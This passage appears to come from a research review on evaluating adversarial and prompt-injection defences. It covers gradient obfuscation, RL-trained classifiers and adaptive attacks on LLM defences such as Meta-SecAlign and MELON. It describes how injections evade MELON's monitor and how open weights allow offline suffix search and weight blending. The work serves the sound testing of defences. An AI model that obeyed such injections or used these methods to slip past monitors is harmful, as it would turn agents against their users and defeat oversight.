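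Athalye and colleagues list several other signs. For example, random sampling may find harmful inputs where the gradient attack finds none, or allowing much larger changes to the input may not increase the attack's success. They caution that the list may not catch every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the later habit of treating a clean result on the list as proof.

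### Reinforcement learning and gradient attacks

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026; a different group from the one behind GCG) describes image classifiers trained in two ways. In supervised training, the model receives the correct label for each image. In reinforcement learning, the model guesses a label and gets a reward if the guess is right, and half of the time the guess is random.

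These are the accuracies of a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes:

| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, a standard gradient attack | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| APGD, a stronger gradient attack | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack, a random search | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Images made on a supervised model | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The attacks limit the change to the image in different ways, so the fair comparison is across each row. Reinforcement learning appears to make the model much more robust against PGD, but the advantage almost disappears against the other attacks. In the last row, transferred images did far more damage than PGD run on the model itself, which is the same clue that Athalye and colleagues described.

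The researchers traced the effect to the gradients during the attack. On the supervised model, consecutive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the steps mostly added up. On the other model it was about −0.2, so they partly cancelled. Two steps of length 1 would end 1.9 from the start in the first case and 1.3 in the second. The other model's gradients were also about a sixth as large. They still contained enough information for a better search, since APGD also uses gradients and succeeded.

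Combining reinforcement learning with training on attacked images gave a more convincing gain. Accuracy was 36.3 percent under APGD and 32.4 percent under Square Attack, compared with 24.9 and 19.6 percent for supervised training on attacked images. But reinforcement learning used 20 times as many passes through the data, so longer training could explain some of the gain. All of these models classify images, and the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes a chatbot's gradients misleading.

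### Attacks adapted to the defence

Athalye and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs after the defence is complete, knowing how it works and bound only by the limits the defender has stated. They also suggest running several attacks and counting an input as broken if any of them succeeds. If two attacks each break a different half of the test set, reporting only one gives a 50 percent success rate, even though an attacker who uses both can break every input.

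*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers commonly test language model defences weakly, by reusing old attack strings or running a generic attack such as GCG on a small budget. The team attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2 percent with AgentDojo's fixed injections to 96 percent with a search in which a language model proposed changes to the injections.

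Attacks on MELON, another of the 12 defences, succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the data, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. An attacker who didn't know this succeeded 76 percent of the time. When the attacker knew the design, the search soon found injections that told the model to ignore them when summarizing, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

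Attackers can adapt gradient attacks too. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) aims its loss at the attention heads most relevant to the attack. It broke an earlier version of SecAlign in 75 percent of cases on a Mistral model but only 20 percent on Llama 3. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend searching over readable text. The *Claudini* result suggests that better algorithms can overcome much of that unreliability when the goal is a fixed output.

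*Claudini* argues that every new defence should have to survive attacks developed by AI agents, which it regards as automated adaptive attacks. Its test on Meta-SecAlign was not itself adaptive, because the agents had developed the algorithms without seeing that model or its defence. An agent that worked directly on the defence might do even better, so surviving the published algorithms would be only a minimal test.

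*AutoDojo* (2026) adapts its injections to each of ten defences and finds that some still protect the agent, especially those that work at the system level instead of relying on the model. Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. But automated attacks can miss weaknesses that people find. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while human attackers together succeeded in every scenario.

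### What open weights change

Chen and colleagues released Meta-SecAlign's weights, so an attacker can compute M(T) just as its developers can. The attacker runs the search on their own computers, where the company operating the final product can't see the failed attempts or block the account. Releasing the weights also let outside researchers find the weaknesses described here, and Chen and colleagues now say that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

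Even with open weights, an attacker may still need an attack that transfers. Someone who plants an injection in a web page usually doesn't know what the user will ask or what instructions the developer has given the agent. In the Meta-SecAlign test, the researchers optimized each suffix with access to the full prompt. A real attacker would need a suffix that works across many prompts, and perhaps also on a copy of the model that the operator has fine-tuned or compressed.

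*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* reports that suffixes built to work on many prompts on one model also worked on a separately released model with a newer version of the defence. An attacker also doesn't need the copies that a developer saves during defensive training. If both the original and the defended weights are public, the attacker can blend them in different proportions to make a series of models that runs from easy to hard to attack, then use the string found on each one as the starting point for the next.

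A company that finds a weakness in its hosted chatbot can change the model for everyone at once, but if the weights are public, it can't update the copies that other people may have built products on.
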